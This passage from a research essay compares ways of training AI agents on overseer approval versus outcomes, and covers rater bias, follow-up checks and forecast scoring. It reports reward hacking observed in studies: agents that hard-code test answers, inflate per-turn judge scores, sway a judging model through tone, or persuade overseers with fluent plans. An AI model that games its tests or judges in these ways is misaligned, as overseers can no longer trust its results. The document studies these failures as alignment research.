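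Outcome reward isn't always better for performance, though. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found that models made no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems when trained with outcome reward, but did make progress when rewarded for parts of a solution. They also warn that simple rewards for partial progress are often biased. They based their own rewards on comparison with a reference solution, which an overseer judging a new plan won't have.

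Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They think MONA will be most useful when developers can't trust either the outcome measure or their own ability to detect hacking.

### An overseer with biased foresight

No human overseer took part in these experiments. Language models scored the tests and summaries, and the researchers calculated the approval for the grid from an agent that already behaved as intended. They also tried adding random errors to that approval. With large errors, the agent had to optimize over more than one step to do the task well, but in at least one setting it still did so without hacking. But random errors don't test the kind of mistake that most raters share.

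A mistake that overseers share would pass straight into training. If they put p, the chance that somebody needs a file from an old folder, at 2% instead of the true 5%, an agent that deletes 20 such folders earns approval as if it saved users 76 minutes, when on average it loses them 110. Outcome reward measured in minutes could eventually correct this, but MONA rules that out because its approval can't depend on results.

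If each estimate can be off by e in either direction, the action that looks best can be up to 2e worse than the best action, and the total loss over T steps can reach 2eT. An error that raises the scores of all available actions equally cancels out under MONA, but ordinary training on the same scores could teach the agent to take unnecessary steps, since each one would add a little extra reward.

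Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behavior if the approval equals the true value of continuing in the best way. If it equals the true value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Neither result covers an overseer who is wrong about the future. The researchers also point out that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. The agent can therefore still get more reward by writing a fluent plan that lowers the overseer's estimate of p.

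In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. This seems reasonable for cases like compressed malware. But MONA makes only the action smaller, and the overseer must still imagine just as much of the future. For example, deleting a folder is a single action, but its consequences may take a year to appear.

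A commenter on the post asked whether agents would learn to impress their judges. The reply described an overseer who carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. At the next step, the overseer sees the menu and approves going back, so the agent is a little slow but still useful. The reply also recommended showing overseers the screen right after each action. Both points depend on the mistake being visible and easy to undo, which is often not true of a bad deletion.

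Single-step hacking also happened in the programming task, where some MONA agents wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but the researchers had to think of adding it. They advise using the largest steps that an overseer can still judge accurately.

Studies of other training methods show that an agent can easily exploit judgments of single steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on an AI judge's score for each turn as well as a reward for the outcome. The judge's scores rose while the results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence without finishing, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room, compared with 0.3% when it learned from outcomes alone. MONA would remove the incentive if the agent did this because every extra turn earned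 another score, but not if each turn simply looked good to the judge. Phasing out the judge's scores early in training, the opposite of MONA's approach, largely solved the problem.

Considering more steps doesn't necessarily help either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot that learned to raise its score by asking several questions at once, whether training covered one reply or a whole conversation.

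The closest follow-up to MONA is Heath's, which replaced the calculated approval in the camera task with approval learned from examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Most of these results also come from single runs of no more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A member of the original team commented on the blog post that the core group had moved on to other work.

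### Forecasts compared with simulated outcomes

Training on simulated outcomes, as in RLHS, can stop a chatbot from inventing product features, which MONA can't do because a false claim that persuades the rater is a single-step hack. But Farquhar and colleagues found that simulated outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking. They still trained the loan agent one step at a time, but based their approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

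Liang and colleagues hide the conversation from the world model, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem, because the chatbot can still influence what the simulated customer buys.

| Failure | Approval without outcomes (MONA) | Rating after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| An early step sets up an undeserved reward later | Training gives no incentive for it | Still possible |
| One false claim persuades the rater | Still possible | Prevented if the outcome exposes the claim |
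| Raters underestimate a rare loss | The agent learns the mistake | Corrected if the simulator gets the frequency right |
| Raters don't see why a good plan would work | The agent probably won't learn the plan | The agent can learn it |

An agent trained with MONA could still learn a multi-step hack by accident if every step looked good to the overseer.

A developer might combine the methods by simulating only events that the agent can't influence later. For the file deletion, the simulations would use nothing the agent had written. The overseer would learn how often somebody needed a file in those simulations and then score the deletion, and training would optimize that step alone. This should correct the overseer's estimate of p without rewarding the agent for setting up later steps, though errors in the simulator would still affect the score.

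Nobody appears to have tested this combination. A fair test would need a task with both problems, such as a file cleanup in which the agent writes its own checklist and overseers underestimate the risk of a rare file loss. Researchers could then compare training on the overseers' forecasts alone, on forecasts made after seeing how often files were lost in simulation, and on complete simulated outcomes. They would have to count both short checklists and lost files, since a method could reduce one and increase the other.

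## Checking ratings against real outcomes

Some of the raters' errors will remain whether a developer trains on forecasts, simulated outcomes or real ones. To measure these errors, the developer can revisit a sample of rated cases once the consequences are known. It should choose the sample at random when it collects the ratings, instead of waiting for complaints.

Rejected actions are harder to check, because a folder the agent left alone can't cause a loss. With the users' permission, the agent could move approved and rejected folders to an archive for a year and log whether anybody opens a file there. That would show how often people need old files, and nobody would lose one. Any follow-up question should be about the result, in minutes or money, because asking whether the decision was good would invite outcome bias.

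### Asking the same users twice

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, present BITE, a browser extension that collects two ratings of the same chatbot conversation. It works like this:

1. A language model checks whether a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini belongs to one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
2. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the conversation on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and trust.
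3. The extension watches the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation.
4. When it finds one, it shows the conversation again, summarizes what the user has done since, and asks for a new rating.

For example, someone who asked about cheap destinations might get the second request when a booking confirmation arrives. The extension also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time in between.

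Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

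Every average got worse, but only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only barely. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

The ratings also came from very few people. If the 71 pairs were independent, 29 drops in clarity and no increases would be almost impossible by chance, yet the p-value is 0.068. The usual approximation for this test gives that value when only four data points change, all in the same direction, so the researchers seem to have combined each person's ratings before testing. This is cautious but leaves little data.

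It's also unclear how many users had seen any consequences. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and those users may not have received a grade within 44 hours. The researchers treat the email only as a stand-in for an outcome, since it doesn't show that the user acted on the chatbot's answer. Ratings could also have fallen for other reasons. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's flattery, and a rating that starts at 5 can only go down. Asking some users again after the same delay, without waiting for a related email, would show how much ratings change anyway.

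Interviews give some idea of what raters can learn from real outcomes. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. BITE shows that a developer can collect such reassessments during everyday use, but the study is too small to estimate the average correction.

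### Larger follow-ups of AI advice

No large study appears to have asked users for the same rating before and after they acted on AI advice. The closest is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

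Of those who had discussed a problem, 76% said they had followed the advice. Right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no clear difference. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the control group. A developer who questioned only people who took the advice might therefore credit it with a benefit that people also reported after talking about hobbies. However, the trial covers one short conversation, and career advice may take longer than three weeks to help.

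*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A language model flagged conversations in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But when users had apparently acted against their own values because of what the AI said, the share was well below average.

This fits the idea that people overrate risky advice until they see its results, but the evidence is indirect because the ratings come from different conversations. The classifier also used expressions of regret as a sign of harm, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average. Users can't report a harm they haven't recognized, even if they are asked for a second rating, so developers should check facts and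 logs as well as opinions.

People who drop out can also distort the results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, of whom only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Without a correction, the error can be large. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users lose a file they needed, and 60% of them answer a follow-up, while only 30% of everyone else does. Then 30 of the 315 replies report a loss, and p, the probability that somebody needs a file, appears to be 9.5% instead of 5%.

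### Scoring the forecasts

If raters gave probabilities, as on the sample form for file deletions, a developer can score them. The Brier score of a single forecast is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if somebody needed a file and 0 if nobody did. Lower scores are better. A rater who says 2% gets 0.0004 if nobody needs a file and 0.9604 if somebody does.

Most of the average score for a rare event comes from luck, so it helps to split it up. The developer groups the cases by forecast and calculates

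average score = q(1 − q) + average of (f_k − q_k)² − average of (q_k − q)²

Here q is the overall share of cases with a loss, f_k is the forecast in group k, and q_k is the share of that group with a loss. The first term depends only on how common losses are. The second measures calibration, and the last measures resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones.

Checking calibration for a rare loss takes hundreds of cases. If raters give each of 400 folders a 2% chance of a loss and they are right, there should be about eight losses. Twenty losses would be more than four standard errors above that, so the developer could be confident that the raters are too optimistic. With 100 folders, the expected number of losses would be two, and there would be a 5% chance of seeing five or more even if the raters were right.

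Calibrated raters can still be unhelpful. Suppose p is 1% for half the folders and 9% for the other half. A rater who says 5% for every folder is perfectly calibrated, but would never approve a deletion and would give up 6.9 minutes on each 1% folder. A rater who can tell the two groups apart would approve deleting the 1% folders. The first rater's average Brier score is 0.0475 and the second's is 0.0459, so the total score barely reflects the difference.

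The Brier score also does not measure how bad a loss is. To check that, the developer has to compare the minutes raters predicted with the minutes people lost, and there may be few losses to compare. The average loss of 300 minutes on the sample form, for instance, comes from only 20 cases and has a standard error of about 134 minutes.

### Correcting many ratings with a few outcomes

A developer may have thousands of foresight ratings but be able to follow up only a hundred of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a way to combine many predictions with a small set of accurate measurements. The predictions in that work come from a machine-learning system, but foresight ratings can take their place. For an average, the formula in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) then becomes

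corrected mean = mean of all foresight ratings + mean of (hindsight − foresight) in the follow-up sample

The second part, called the rectifier, estimates the error that raters share.

In the RLHS experiment, people rated a shopping chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, so the correction is −1.09 points. If the developer also had 10,000 immediate ratings of this chatbot, with an average of 3.80, the corrected mean would be 2.71.

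The correction helps only if the foresight and hindsight ratings are related. In this experiment, the standard deviation was 0.94 for the foresight ratings and 1.55 for the hindsight ratings. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5 between the ratings, the correction would have a standard error of about 0.14, slightly better than the 0.155 from averaging the 100 hindsight ratings alone. If the correlation were below about 0.3, the correction would make the estimate noisier. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the foresight ratings less weight in both parts of the formula, but they can't help much if they are poor predictors of the hindsight ratings.

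For file deletions, outcomes vary far more than forecasts. Suppose raters value a deletion at +3.8 minutes, and a follow-up of 400 deletions finds that the results were on average 9.3 minutes worse than forecast, with a standard error of 3.4. The corrected value is −5.5 minutes. The developer can be fairly sure that the raters are too optimistic, because the correction is 2.7 standard errors from zero. But the developer can be less sure that the deletion does harm, because the corrected value is only 1.6 standard errors below zero.

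The method assumes that the follow-up cases are a random sample of the same population as the other cases. A correction based on users who complained would fail, and one based on a different AI system might also fail.

### Measuring the correction again after training

The average rating of the second chatbot, which was trained with simulated outcomes (RLHS), rose from 3.69 to 3.71 when raters knew the outcome, a correction of +0.02. A developer who had measured only the first chatbot's correction and applied it to both would estimate 2.65 for the first and 2.60 for the second, and would choose the first. Yet people who knew the outcome rated the second over a point higher. Applying +0.02 to both would also lead to the wrong choice.

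Both chatbots started from the same model, so the difference comes from their training. Training on immediate ratings can widen the gap the developer is trying to correct. A correction estimated on one system therefore can't be reused on the next, and the developer has to estimate it again after each round of training.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested when a correction learned on one version of a chatbot carries over to others. A cheap AI judge scored five versions' answers to 4,961 prompts, and a stronger model, GPT-5, supplied the scores they treated as correct. They learned how to convert the cheap judge's scores into GPT-5's on a base version, then checked a small sample from each of the other versions to see whether the converted scores were still too high or too low on average.

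The conversion worked for a premium model, a version with a different prompt and a near-copy of the base version. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, whose true average was 0.31 lower than the conversion predicted. When a version fails the check, Landesberg and Narayan recommend either learning a new conversion or not reporting an absolute score. But GPT-5 also judged the answers without seeing any consequences, and a chatbot that has learned to please raters may be harder to catch than a deliberately unhelpful one, which is an easy case.

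The check needs more follow-ups to detect a smaller change. If the differences between paired ratings vary as much as they would for the first RLHS chatbot with uncorrelated ratings, about 22 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.09 points. The same chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points takes about 2,600 pairs. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave an average near zero, so the developer should check important groups of cases separately.

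### Estimating late results from early signals

Remeasuring the correction is slow if each check takes a year. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a long-term effect from several early signals, called surrogates. The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome given those signals and what was known about each person beforehand.

Suppose past records show that each script that fails in the month after a deletion is associated with 40 minutes lost over the year, and each search for a missing file with 60 minutes. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version of its cleanup agent. Per 100 deletions, the new version causes five more failed scripts and two more searches than the old one. The estimated extra loss is 5 × 40 + 2 × 60 = 320 minutes per 100 deletions, or 3.2 minutes per deletion.

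This estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The two groups of users are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- The new version affects the year's losses only through the early signals.
- The signals predict losses in the experiment as they did in the past records.

The second assumption fails if an accounting program needs a deleted file only once a year, because nothing goes wrong in the first month. It also fails if the new version hides error messages. Fewer users would then notice failed scripts and search for files, and the index would improve even though losses had not fallen.

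Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location and estimated them using data from three others. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, and the standard errors were 35% smaller.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared estimates based on 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes with a significant benefit after 63 days, the 14-day estimates identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another. Much of the agreement may come from changes that made little difference on either measure.

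*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that effects rarely change from good to bad over time, but named content quality as one exception. When Facebook turned off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. This is worrying for chatbots because an answer that pleases people immediately may also be low-quality.

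The participants also warned that early signals work only for similar experiments and can become unreliable when a company targets them. For example, if users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as well. The immediate ratings in RLHS seem to have become unreliable in the same way once training targeted them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that developers need at least some long experiments to check their signals.

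### Giving less weight to suspect ratings

Another approach is to identify biased ratings before the outcomes are known. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that bias influenced a rater's choice. They use this estimate to set β in the choice rule separately for each comparison:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

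where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. A correct choice that is outnumbered three to one can then still win, because its β is more than three times as large.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke known biases, such as the problem about Linda the bank teller. They marked the biased answer as preferred in three of every four training comparisons. A model trained with a fixed β of 1 then answered correctly 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted β and 42.4% for the original model.

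These biased choices were simulated, and every question had a known correct answer. The method also depended heavily on the judge recognizing the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for four types that it recognized less than 55% of the time.

Forecasting errors about rare losses may well belong to the second group. A judge can spot the error in the Linda problem from logic alone, but it can't tell that a 2% risk estimate is too low for a file deletion unless it knows how often people need old files. If the judge treats approvals as suspect instead, the trained agent will avoid safe deletions as well as harmful ones.

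Reducing β for everyone doesn't help either. If 87% of raters choose the deletion and β is 0.5 per minute, the fitted value is +3.8 minutes. Halving β for all of these choices raises the fitted value to +7.6 minutes, which increases the error.

A developer can use its follow-up sample to test the judge. If raters overrate suspect deletions by 15 minutes and the others by only two, the judge is usefully separating larger errors from smaller ones. If they overrate both by nine minutes, changing the weights won't fix the error, and the developer should correct the raters' estimate of p instead.
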